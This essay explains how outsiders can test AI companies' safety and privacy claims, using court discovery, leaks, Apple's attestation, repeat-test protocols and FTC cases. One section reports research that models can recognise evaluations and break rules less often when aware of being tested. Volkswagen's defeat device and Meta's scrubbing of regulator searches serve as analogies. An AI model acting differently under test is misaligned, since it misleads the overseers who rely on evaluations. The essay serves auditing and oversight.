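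An outsider can put a unique string in a chat and later check whether the company's model reproduces it. If it doesn't, that is weak evidence that the company keeps its promise, because the model may not memorise text it saw once, the company may filter such strings out, or it may have used the chats to train a different system. If the model does reproduce the string, the company may still have kept its promise, since the text could have reached it by another route, such as a browser extension.

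Outsiders can test claims about what leaves a device by monitoring its network traffic. If an app's maker promises that voice recordings never leave the phone, a tester can look for an upload. Encryption usually hides the contents, but a large transfer just after each recording is suspicious, and a tester who controls the phone can sometimes decrypt it. Finding no upload is weak evidence that the promise is true, because the app may send the data days later or only from some phones. Monitoring traffic also can't show what the company does with data once it arrives.

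Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people in the EU ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. To test a 30-day deletion promise, someone could delete a chat, wait until the 30 days have passed and then request their data. A reply containing the chat would be strong evidence against the promise, unless an exception applied. But the chat could be missing from the reply and still exist, either because staff did not search the backups or because the company had separated the chat from the person's name and could no longer match the two.

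### The order to keep deleted chats

Discovery in a lawsuit can force a company to reveal records that no user could get. The New York Times and other publishers sought ChatGPT's output logs as evidence in their copyright case against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025), even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. She refused to reconsider a few days later, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

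The order is some evidence that OpenAI had been deleting chats until then, as it claimed. Wang described the logs as data "that OpenAI has been destroying", and the publishers complained that chats were disappearing. But this doesn't show that every deleted chat was erased within 30 days.

OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved on 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the company still had to preserve the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep saving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI wrote on 22 October that it was still storing data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could see it. An American who deleted a chat in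 June 2025 therefore couldn't assume that it was gone when the order ended.

The publishers also wanted to read chats that users had not deleted. On 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the de-identification as "intended to remove or mask" private information. That caution is sensible, because if the process left an identifier in only one chat in a thousand, 20,000 of the chats would still contain one.

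The publishers, by contrast, alleged that the sample contained so many redactions that it was unusable, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the dispute. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce another 88 million logs.

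Discovery gave outsiders far more than any test account could, but it depends on the company finding and disclosing its own records. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its search tools for two years. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) says they argued that an employee's sworn testimony contradicted what the company had told them. These are one side's accusations, and OpenAI has called an earlier claim that it destroyed data false. Discovery can also miss a practice if the lawyers ask for the wrong records. Courts keep much of the material confidential, and most companies never face such a lawsuit.

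### What leaks can reveal

Employees and contractors can see practices that leave no trace outside the company. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked internal documents and real prompts, that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats could include sensitive personal information. *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the programme involved hundreds of outside contractors, who did not see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but acknowledged that some can remain. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers.

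The leak revealed the scale of the work, but it doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI broke a promise. Cornelißen points out that OpenAI's help pages provide the basis for this kind of review. Two users have since filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading them about how private their chats are, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The outcome may depend on how a user would reasonably have understood the published policies.

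The absence of leaks is also weak evidence of good conduct. Staff may have signed confidentiality agreements or fear losing their jobs, and perhaps only a few engineers know how long the company keeps backups. A leaked document can mislead if it describes a plan that the company never carried out. Reporters should look for a second source, as Cox did by seeing actual prompts as well as documents.

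### How Apple makes a privacy promise checkable

A company can reduce the need for such investigation by letting outsiders inspect the software that handles users' data. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, to allow this. Apple promises that the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and don't keep it afterwards.

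Willison (2024) quotes Apple's two central commitments. Apple would publish the software image (the complete package a server runs) of every production version, and users' devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running a published version.

The proof uses a process called attestation. When Apple releases a version of the software, it adds the version's fingerprint to a public log. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from all of the software, so changing even one character would change it. When a server starts, its hardware calculates the fingerprint of the software it is running and signs the result with a secret key. A user's device sends a request only after checking that the signature is valid and the fingerprint is in the log.

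The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove or alter old ones without detection. To run a version that secretly saved users' requests, Apple would have to publish it for anyone to examine, or users' devices wouldn't use it.

Researchers can examine the software on their own computers. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let them inspect a release, check that the log is consistent, and run the server software on a Mac to modify and debug it. Apple also published the source code of some components and pays people who find security flaws.

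This turns part of a process claim into a claim about software that outsiders can test. They no longer have to take Apple's word for which program is running, but they still have to trust several other things:

- The hardware has to report honestly. Someone who extracted a server's secret key, or tampered with the chip before delivery, could make a false report look genuine.
- Apple also writes the software on the user's device that performs the check, and Private Cloud Compute doesn't protect data that the device sends to another service.
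- Somebody competent has to read the published software. Much of it is available only in compiled form, which is harder to understand than source code, and a flaw can go unnoticed for years in either.

A thorough inspection that finds no hidden copy of users' data makes it less likely that one exists but doesn't rule it out, just as a failed attack on a filter doesn't rule out that another attack could succeed.

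In 2026 Apple extended the system to servers in Google's data centres, which means trusting more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says these servers use chips from Nvidia, Intel and Google. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the system. For parts that an attacker could use to steal data, attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple also wrote that it would phase in the new servers' full protections during a summer preview. A tester would need to know which protections were active on the day of the test, because the general promise didn't yet hold for every server.

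Few small deployers could build anything like this. A cheaper option is to store less. OpenAI offers some business customers Zero Data Retention, under which it never logs their prompts or the answers. The 2025 preservation order did not affect those customers, because there were no logs to preserve. Outsiders can't confirm from an ordinary account that the logs don't exist, but a promise never to store data can fail in fewer ways than a promise to delete it later.

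## Repeat tests, and companies that adapt to being tested

A test result describes a product as it was when it was tested. The company can replace the model, retune a filter or change a default setting the next day, and may not tell its customers.

Companies also react to tests. A company that learns of a failure can fix the cause or block only the examples it has seen. Blocking the examples takes less work, and the company will then get a perfect score if someone repeats the published test. A company might also work out which accounts belong to testers and treat those accounts more carefully than others. Anyone repeating a test has to distinguish blocked examples and special treatment of testers from a real improvement.

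### A protocol for repeat tests

Before the first round, the tester writes a large pool of prompts and splits it at random. One part is a fixed set that the tester publishes with the first results and reruns in every round. The tester keeps the rest hidden and uses a fresh portion of it in each round. Because the split is random, the fixed and hidden prompts should be about equally hard.

Suppose both sets fail 30% of the time in the first round. The table gives some invented results for a second round.

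| Fixed set | Hidden set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | The company fixed the underlying problem |
| 5% | 29% | The company blocked the published examples |
| 31% | 30% | Nothing relevant changed |

The tester can use each hidden prompt only once, because sending it to a chatbot puts it in the company's logs. After each round, the tester can publish the prompts it used so that others can check the scoring. Filing the whole pool of prompts under embargo at the start proves that the tester did not write easier or harder ones later.

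With the fixed set, the tester can compare rounds prompt by prompt. For example, 20 of 200 prompts might change from fail to pass and four from pass to fail. If the product had not changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as lopsided as 20 to 4 would occur by chance less than once in 600 tests. Hidden prompts differ from round to round, so they need larger samples. A drop in the failure rate from 30% to 20% could easily be chance with 50 prompts per round, but with 200 it would happen by chance only about one time in fifty.

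Each round should use accounts from the earlier test, older accounts never used for testing, and new accounts, with prompts assigned to them at random. If the accounts from the earlier test pass far more often than the others on the same day, the company may be singling them out. The product's memory of past chats could also cause this difference, so the older accounts never used for testing need a similar amount of ordinary use.

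The log should record the date, account and output of every query. It should also record when the company could first have known about the test, whether from a request for comment, a private disclosure or the published report. Running ten prompts a day between rounds helps testers see when the product changes.

### Facebook's promises about housing advertisements

The best-documented series of repeat tests concerns Facebook's advertising system. The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits housing advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, religion, sex, disability and several other characteristics. In October 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, bought a Facebook advertisement aimed at house hunters. The advertisement excluded anyone to whom Facebook had assigned an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it 15 minutes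 after ProPublica placed the order.

ProPublica clarified that the advertisement in this first test was in Facebook's housing categories but did not offer housing. The test showed that advertisers could exclude people by race, but not that Facebook would approve an unlawful advertisement for a flat.

Facebook responded with promises specific enough to test. Egan, a company vice president, wrote in *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2016) that Facebook would build tools to detect housing, employment and credit ads and automatically disable ethnic targeting for them. Facebook's *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity* (2017) added that it would reject any such ad that included or excluded the ethnic segments. Advertisers who used any other audience segment would have to certify that they were complying with anti-discrimination law.

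In November 2017 ProPublica reused the 2016 targeting in an advertisement for a fictional apartment. The reporters also tried excluding groups they had not tested before, including Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every advertisement, all but one within three minutes, and never asked for certification. The only changes the reporters could find were that "Ethnic Affinity" had been renamed "Multicultural Affinity" and moved to a different menu.

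The article says ProPublica bought "dozens" of advertisements, while ProPublica's explanation of its methods says "more than a dozen". The discrepancy matters little here because all of them got through. Repeating the old advertisement showed that Facebook had not fixed the reported example, and the new exclusions showed that it had not kept its wider promise.

Ami Vora, a Facebook vice president, blamed a "technical failure" and said the system had "successfully flagged millions of ads". That figure doesn't show how reliable the system was unless we also know how many ads it missed. Facebook could have argued that its promise covered only advertisements "that we identify as offering" housing, which arguably excludes undetected ones. Vora instead conceded that the advertisements should have triggered the extra checks.

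ProPublica's rules generally forbid impersonation, but its editors made an exception because they saw no other way to test the system. The reporters deleted each advertisement as soon as Facebook approved it, so that hardly anyone could see it.

Within days, Facebook disabled the option to exclude the ethnic segments, according to Fortune (2017). The change was easier for outsiders to check than the earlier promise, because a tester only had to see whether the option was still there.

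Fair-housing groups then copied ProPublica's method, using invented housing companies. ProPublica (2018) reports that Facebook by then blocked exclusions by race, but the groups could still exclude "soccer moms", people interested in disabled parking permits and people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. ProPublica bought its own advertisements a couple of weeks later and met certification screens in most of its tests, while the groups had met them in only some. The groups' lawyer said that too many things differed between the tests to explain the discrepancy. Running the same advertisements on the same day could have ruled out several explanations. ProPublica could also exclude people interested in Telemundo, so that gap didn't depend on who was testing.

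### The settlements, and a problem that moved

In March 2019 Facebook settled five legal actions over discriminatory advertising. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) describes a separate portal for housing, employment and credit advertisements, where advertisers cannot target people by age, gender, ethnic affinity or ZIP code. Facebook also agreed to let the plaintiffs test the platform, which few outside testers have the right to do.

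The settlements mainly restricted the choices that advertisers make. Facebook's algorithms still decided which members of the chosen audience saw an advertisement. Later that year, ProPublica reported on a company's advertisement to recruit drivers. The company had no preference for men, but 87% of the more than 20,000 people who saw the advertisement were men. One advertisement can't show how common such a skew is or what caused it. Researchers had developed a better method, in which they run paired advertisements with the same targeting so that differences in who sees them come from the platform.

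In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and settled at once. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed, according to Reuters (2022). The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* describes the main remedy, a "Variance Reduction System" that adjusts who sees housing advertisements.

The system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people eligible to see it. If men and women in the eligible audience each account for half of advertising views, but men get only 40% of the views of one advertisement, its variance is 10%. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Court oversight was to last until 27 June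 2026.

An outside firm, Guidehouse, checks the results. Meta pays Guidehouse and supplies the aggregated figures from which the firm recalculates the variance, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). Guidehouse runs no test advertisements, so it can confirm Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the underlying counts.

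Imana and colleagues ran the same advertisements with and without the system, using only the access any advertiser has. The system reduced variance, but the advertisements it adjusted reached fewer people, and the advertiser paid more for each person reached.

They also found ways to meet the targets without helping many people. The targets count views, so showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few women would improve its balance. An advertisement with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million, so a company could apply the system only to small advertisers. The settlement's terms leave room for both, but this isn't evidence that Meta did either. Any repeated test can have the same problem, because a company that knows the exact measure can improve its score without improving what the test is meant to measure.

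### The two rounds of Grok tests

Reuters ran its second round of Grok prompts less than two weeks after the first. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports Reuters' findings, including the dates and totals.

| Dates in 2026 | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

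The testers were six men and three women in the United States and Britain. The photographs showed the testers themselves, so the unwilling friends and strangers they described to Grok were fictional. In 31 of the 45 first-round failures, they had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't cover those.

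DW dates X's announcement to a Wednesday, which was 14 January, the day the testing began. A company could say that its new restrictions were still reaching users during the first round, but that excuse is much weaker for the second round, nearly two weeks later.

The fall from 82% to 67% is harder to interpret. The second round came five days after Reuters first asked for comment, so the company had time to make changes. Reuters could not tell whether the model, the policy or chance was responsible. If Grok had not changed and the prompts were independent, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Prompts from nine people aren't fully independent, which makes chance a more plausible explanation. The rounds also differed in size, so at least some prompts had no counterpart in the other round.

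Across both rounds, 24 prompts produced no sexualised picture of the person, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it did not respond, gave a generic error message or produced pictures of different people. Testers should log each of these outcomes separately, because an error could come from a safeguard or from an overloaded server.

X and its AI company, xAI, did not say whether they had changed anything between the rounds. xAI repeatedly answered Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies", which did not specifically rebut any of the failures Reuters documented.

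### Meta's advertising library

Some audits rely on the audited company's own search tool. Meta's Ad Library lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and officials in several countries have used it to look for scams. Reuters (2025), citing internal documents, reports how Meta responded when it realised that Japanese regulators were using such searches as a "simple test" of its enforcement.

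Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most often to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking results from both the library and the platforms. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". By the end, staff had found no scam advertisements for four days in a row, and a prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing.

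Meta then used the tactic in other countries, with a keyword list for each country "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library to show only active advertisements by default, so previously blocked ones no longer appeared in searches. Meta's systems re-examined every advertisement that a new search returned, giving the company another chance to remove it.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scams from the library was not misleading, because the company also removed them from its systems. Stone said that fewer scams in the library "means there are fewer scam ads on the platform", and cited a 50% fall in user reports of scams over the past year.

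Stone is right that the deleted advertisements could no longer cheat anyone. But the regulators' search gave a reasonable sample only until Meta started removing the specific advertisements it found. After that, a clean search is little evidence about the advertisements it would have missed. Suppose 10,000 scam advertisements are running, and the regulators' usual keywords find 400 of them. If staff delete those 400, the regulators' count falls by 100% while the true number falls by 4%.

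Repeating the same search can then make the results less representative, since each search may prompt the company to remove more of the advertisements it returns. An auditor should save the results of the first search immediately, include inactive advertisements, and hold back some search terms for later rounds. Scammers' less obvious phrases are useful for those rounds because they are less likely to be on the company's list.

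The auditor also needs evidence from outside the library. Volunteers can donate copies of the advertisements they see, although Facebook stopped one such project in 2021. Testers can also try to place advertisements of their own. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces an article in which Horwitz tried to place banned cryptocurrency advertisements through three resellers of Meta advertising accounts. The first advertisements went live within 20 minutes, and Horwitz told everyone who responded that he was a reporter.

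The type of account mattered in that test. The resellers' accounts were protected from automatic removal, while Meta's systems often shut down flagged advertisements from ordinary customers immediately, as Horwitz had confirmed in an earlier trial. An auditor who used only an ordinary account could have concluded that the filter worked.

The location of a repeat test also affects what it finds. When Taiwan required Meta to verify advertisers, blocked advertisements went to users in other countries instead, according to the company's documents. A retest in Taiwan alone would have found the improvement there but missed the scams that had moved elsewhere.

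### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Meta's staff removed real scams, even if they chose which ones with regulators in mind. Volkswagen went further and sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and behaved differently during it.

Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The cars' software recognised that pattern from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, it reduced them, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed.

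Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference without seeing any code. In work commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, they drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one exceeded the US limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

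Volkswagen blamed technical problems for its cars' high road emissions and, in December 2014, recalled cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that their road emissions were still too high. After regulators threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, the company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

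An AI tester can make a similar comparison by sending the same requests twice, once so that they look like an official test and once so that they look like ordinary use. Requests look like a test if they come through the developer interface, belong to a well-known benchmark or come from an account registered to a research institute. Requests from a new account on a home connection, worded as customers would word them, are closer to ordinary use. If the results differ, findings from one setting don't carry over to the other. The difference doesn't show that anyone intended it. In Volkswagen's case, it took an admission to establish intent.

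### AI models that recognise a test

With an AI model, this kind of gap can arise without any decision by the company. A model may be able to identify a test from the text of the prompt alone, particularly if the scenario is too neat or the names are obvious placeholders. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. A model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Recognising a test matters only if it changes behaviour, and OpenAI and Apollo Research's joint study of covert rule-breaking, published in September 2025, found that models broke rules less often when they were aware of being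 evaluated. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

A mystery shopper can therefore go unnoticed by the company and still write messages that the model recognizes as a test. Consumer products often don't show the model's full reasoning, so the tester may never find out. As a precaution, the tester can mix the test conversations with real ones that users have donated, then ask people and a second model to pick out the tests. If they do no better than chance, the scripts are probably realistic enough. If they do much better, the tester should rewrite the scripts to match the spelling, digressions and half-finished questions in the donated chats.

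Evaluation awareness can make the measured failure rate too low, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Testing more prompts that are equally artificial will not correct this. A confirmed failure still refutes an absolute claim, even if the model detected the test. If a model helps with a harmful request because it takes the situation for fiction, the measured rate may instead overstate how often it fails with real users. The tester should repeat such a request in a more realistic conversation before publishing a rate.

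## What regulators can demand, and why policies are worded as they are

A tester who wants to disprove a safety claim has to find a failure, and may miss one because the sample is small or the model recognises the test. US regulators can instead ask what evidence the company had when it published the claim, and act if that evidence was inadequate.

### The duty to have evidence first

Substantiation is the legal duty to hold adequate evidence for a factual claim before publishing it. In its 1984 policy, the FTC reasons that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product also implies having a reasonable basis for it. A company that advertises that its filter stops every attack is therefore also claiming to have evidence that it does. If nobody at the company tested the filter, that second claim is false even if the filter works.

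Suppose a company advertises complete redaction in January and first tests the software in March, with excellent results. It still broke the law in January, though the FTC may consider the March results when deciding whether to sue or how strict an order to seek.

How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have those tests. Otherwise, the FTC weighs the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A hospital redaction tool would need more evidence than a recipe chatbot, because a missed name can reveal a patient's identity.

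Tests that find no violations can't alone fully support an absolute claim taken literally, but a product's design can give some claims better support. If an app has no permission to use the network, for example, its developer has a good basis for claiming that it can't upload recordings.

This reverses much of the burden of proof, because the company has to produce its evidence, but the FTC still has to show that the evidence was inadequate. Outsiders rarely see this process, because the FTC makes its requests privately and seldom announces an investigation before it ends. Private plaintiffs may not be able to demand evidence in the same way. A California appeals court held in 2003 that they must prove an advertisement false, and that only public prosecutors can demand the evidence behind it. Outside tests therefore matter most when no regulator is interested.

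### What a reasonable reader would understand

Before asking for evidence, a regulator has to decide what the company claimed. In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) said it considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to find anyone who was misled. It presumes that express claims and claims about health and safety are material.

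If reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, a company is liable for the false one. It isn't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is someone who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The FTC judges a claim aimed at doctors by what a well-informed doctor would understand, and a claim aimed at children by what a child would. It considers the whole advertisement, but accurate text may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline.

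LexisNexis's "hallucination-free linked legal citations" is a hard case under these rules. A regulator would ask how a reasonable lawyer understood the phrase. Lawyers are trained to notice limiting words such as "linked", which favours the narrow reading that the promise covers only linked citations. The broader reading appears in the news headline and the court filing, but these don't show what a substantial number of lawyers believed, and no regulator has brought a case that would settle the question.

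A survey could provide better evidence. Suppose 200 lawyers read the original page and another 200 read a copy without the word "hallucination-free". If 45% of the first group and 15% of the second expect the answers to contain nothing invented, the word accounts for a difference of 30 percentage points. Tushnet (2019) writes in *On Puffery* that almost any court would grant relief if an advertisement deceived 25% of consumers after subtracting the control group's percentage. Outsiders can run such a survey without access to the product and use the results to decide which reading of a claim to test.

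### Where puffery begins

Puffery is praise too vague for the law to treat as a factual claim. Tushnet, a professor at Harvard Law School, quotes a federal appeals court that divides it into two kinds: boasts so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on them, and claims of superiority too vague to be more than opinion. "The most thoughtful AI assistant" is probably puffery, but "Removes all 18 HIPAA identifiers" is not, because anyone can check it.

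A company whose filter has failed would be making a weak argument if it called "unbypassable" obvious exaggeration, because buyers choose a security product for the protection the word describes. The FTC rejected a similar defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". It accepted that nobody expected a real miracle, but found that the phrase, alongside other exaggerated claims, would lead buyers to think the antenna was better than others.

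Tushnet criticises the usual justification for allowing puffery, that consumers ignore it. She argues that judges assume this without evidence, and that companies would hardly pay for words that had no effect. In her view, courts should ask whether a claim is specific enough to be proved false and whether judges can decide the matter.

Tushnet's approach would matter for technical claims that buyers don't fully understand. In 2008 a court treated the television specification "1080p" as puffery because the buyer didn't know what it meant. A year later another court refused to follow that reasoning in a case against Sony, whose sets could not display a 1080p signal. Tushnet sides with the second court, because people can rely on a technical term without being able to define it. A hospital that buys software for its low "hallucination rate" similarly relies on a term it may not be able to define.

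### IntelliVision and "zero bias"

IntelliVision's face recognition software went into home security systems and smart home touch panels. The FTC's December 2024 case covered a zero-error claim and an impossibility claim.

Part of the evidence on bias came from the standards agency NIST, which had tested IntelliVision's algorithms and published results showing that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged in its complaint that the company had no testing to support its claim of "zero gender or racial bias". On spoofing, which means fooling a scanner with a photo or video, the FTC alleged only that the company's testing was insufficient to support an unqualified claim.

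Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who later became the agency's chairman, supported both charges but explained the one about bias separately. People disagree about whether to judge software's bias by its error rates across groups, its developers' intentions, or how carefully they trained it. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to choose between these definitions. Because IntelliVision had used the word "bias" without defining it, the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One was that the software had equal rates of false positives (accepting the wrong person) and false negatives (rejecting the right one) across race and sex, but its error rates differed between these groups.

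Ferguson supported the spoofing charge "without reservation" and described the claim that a photo or video could not fool the software as categorical. The claim was unambiguous but lacked evidence.

His reasoning puts the burden of ambiguity on whoever writes the claim, and the word "zero" makes that burden heavy. Suppose IntelliVision had tested 1,000 men and 1,000 women and found a 2% error rate for both. At 95% confidence, the true rates could still differ by up to about 1.2 percentage points in either direction. The company could have published those figures, but they would not have established zero bias, even if bias meant only a difference in error rates between men and women.

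The settlement prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance across demographic groups or its ability to detect spoofing. The company also can't make claims about these subjects without competent and reliable testing. The order did not require the company to pay anything. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said the maximum penalty for breaking a final order was $51,744 per violation. The commissioners approved the final order unanimously in January 2025, after the FTC received no public comments.

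### Workado and the wrong kind of text

Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a detector meant to identify AI-written text. According to a complaint the FTC announced in April 2025, independent testing found the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. If half the texts were human-written, random guessing would score about 50%.

A claim of 98% accuracy allows for some errors, so it isn't absolute. The problem was its scope. The FTC alleged that Workado had claimed this accuracy for many types of text, including output from ChatGPT and Claude. But according to the Federal Register's (2025) summary of the complaint, the model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy.

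Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the FTC's allegation that Workado had not created, trained or fine-tuned the model, and had never tested it on the kind of text its users typically submit. This makes the case especially relevant to deployers. A company that repeats a supplier's accuracy figure is making its own claim to its customers, and needs evidence that the figure holds for their use.

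The August 2025 final order requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about its detector's effectiveness and to keep that evidence. Workado must also email eligible customers about the settlement and, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025), report to the FTC on its compliance every year for four years. CyberScoop reports that Workado must have the evidence each time it repeats a claim, so it can't rely on one good test result indefinitely.

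Neither this order nor the one against IntelliVision specifies how many tests are enough. Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing, and expects them to require information on how a model was trained and tested. Until those standards are settled, a company can't be sure that its testing will satisfy the regulator.

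### Pieces and the undefined error rate

Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. Supporting that claim would take about 300,000 test cases with no severe hallucinations. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said its figures were accurate. The two sides settled in September 2024.

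There is less public evidence than in the other two cases. Texas did not publish its own estimate of the software's error rate, so the settlement does not establish how often the software invented something serious. The settlement also included no fine.

The remedy is more useful to outsiders than the allegation. For five years, Pieces must clearly define any metric it advertises for its AI's output and explain how it was calculated. It must also tell customers about its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

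Definitions can greatly change such a figure. Suppose reviewers find invented information in 400 of 100,000 summaries and judge one case to be severe. The company could advertise an error rate of 1 in 100,000, while a critic could report 1 in 250. Counting individual statements instead of summaries would lower the advertised rate further. Once the definition is public, a hospital can decide whether it agrees with the company's definition of "severe", and a tester can use the same unit. But the settlement doesn't require Pieces to advertise an error rate.

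### Oregon's suit against OpenAI

On 17 November 2026, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law. The state alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing that it lacked adequate protections, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The state also disputes statements that ChatGPT for Teens had closed existing safety gaps, according to Megaw's *Oregon Says ChatGPT’s Teen Safety Tools Don’t Work* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

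One part of the case does not require testing the chatbot. OpenAI's help page describes linking a parent's account as optional. *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety* (Nair, 2026) reports the state's argument that a teenager can therefore use ChatGPT without any parent able to receive an alert. OpenAI's policies require a parent's consent, but the state alleges that before August 2026 the company did not check for it when teenagers signed up. If so, a phone number or email address was enough to open an account.

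The state relies heavily on Common Sense Media's tests of teenage accounts for evidence of how the protections perform. It cites the missing alerts, the crisis referrals that ChatGPT did not make, and the accounts registered to adults that stayed in adult mode after testers said they were 13. OpenAI objects that the alert tests were affected by the delay after linking, and said a technical issue might also have held up alerts, according to Nair.

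That objection could help OpenAI against the allegation that alerts don't work, but it does little against the allegation about optional linking, because a delay doesn't explain why parents without linked accounts receive no alerts. Still, optional linking is misleading only if OpenAI gave parents the impression that the alerts covered every teenager. OpenAI's description limits them to parents with linked accounts and to "limited high-risk situations". The outcome may depend on how prominently OpenAI stated those limits, and on what a reasonable parent understood from the rest of its publicity.

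The state goes further in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), saying that multiple studies show ChatGPT exposing children to harmful messages about self-harm, eating disorders and suicide. Such studies can show that failures happen, but to prove deception, the state also has to connect those failures to something OpenAI told the public.

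OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, issued nearly the same statement as the company had given in October, when Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the October statement at length. In it, the company called its protections for young users "industry-leading" and conceded that "no system can be perfect". "Industry-leading" compares OpenAI with its rivals and is vague enough that a court might treat it as puffery. "No system can be perfect" is a qualifier, but it was published after the tests, so it can't show what parents understood before them.

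Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion, civil penalties, effective age checks, and parental controls that work as advertised. According to Nair, Rayfield said his office based the sum on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it. The sum does not estimate how often the protections failed, and the state would have to prove its losses at trial.

### What the new state AI laws add

Consumer protection law mostly applies once a company chooses to make a claim, but three newer state laws require the largest AI developers to publish something.

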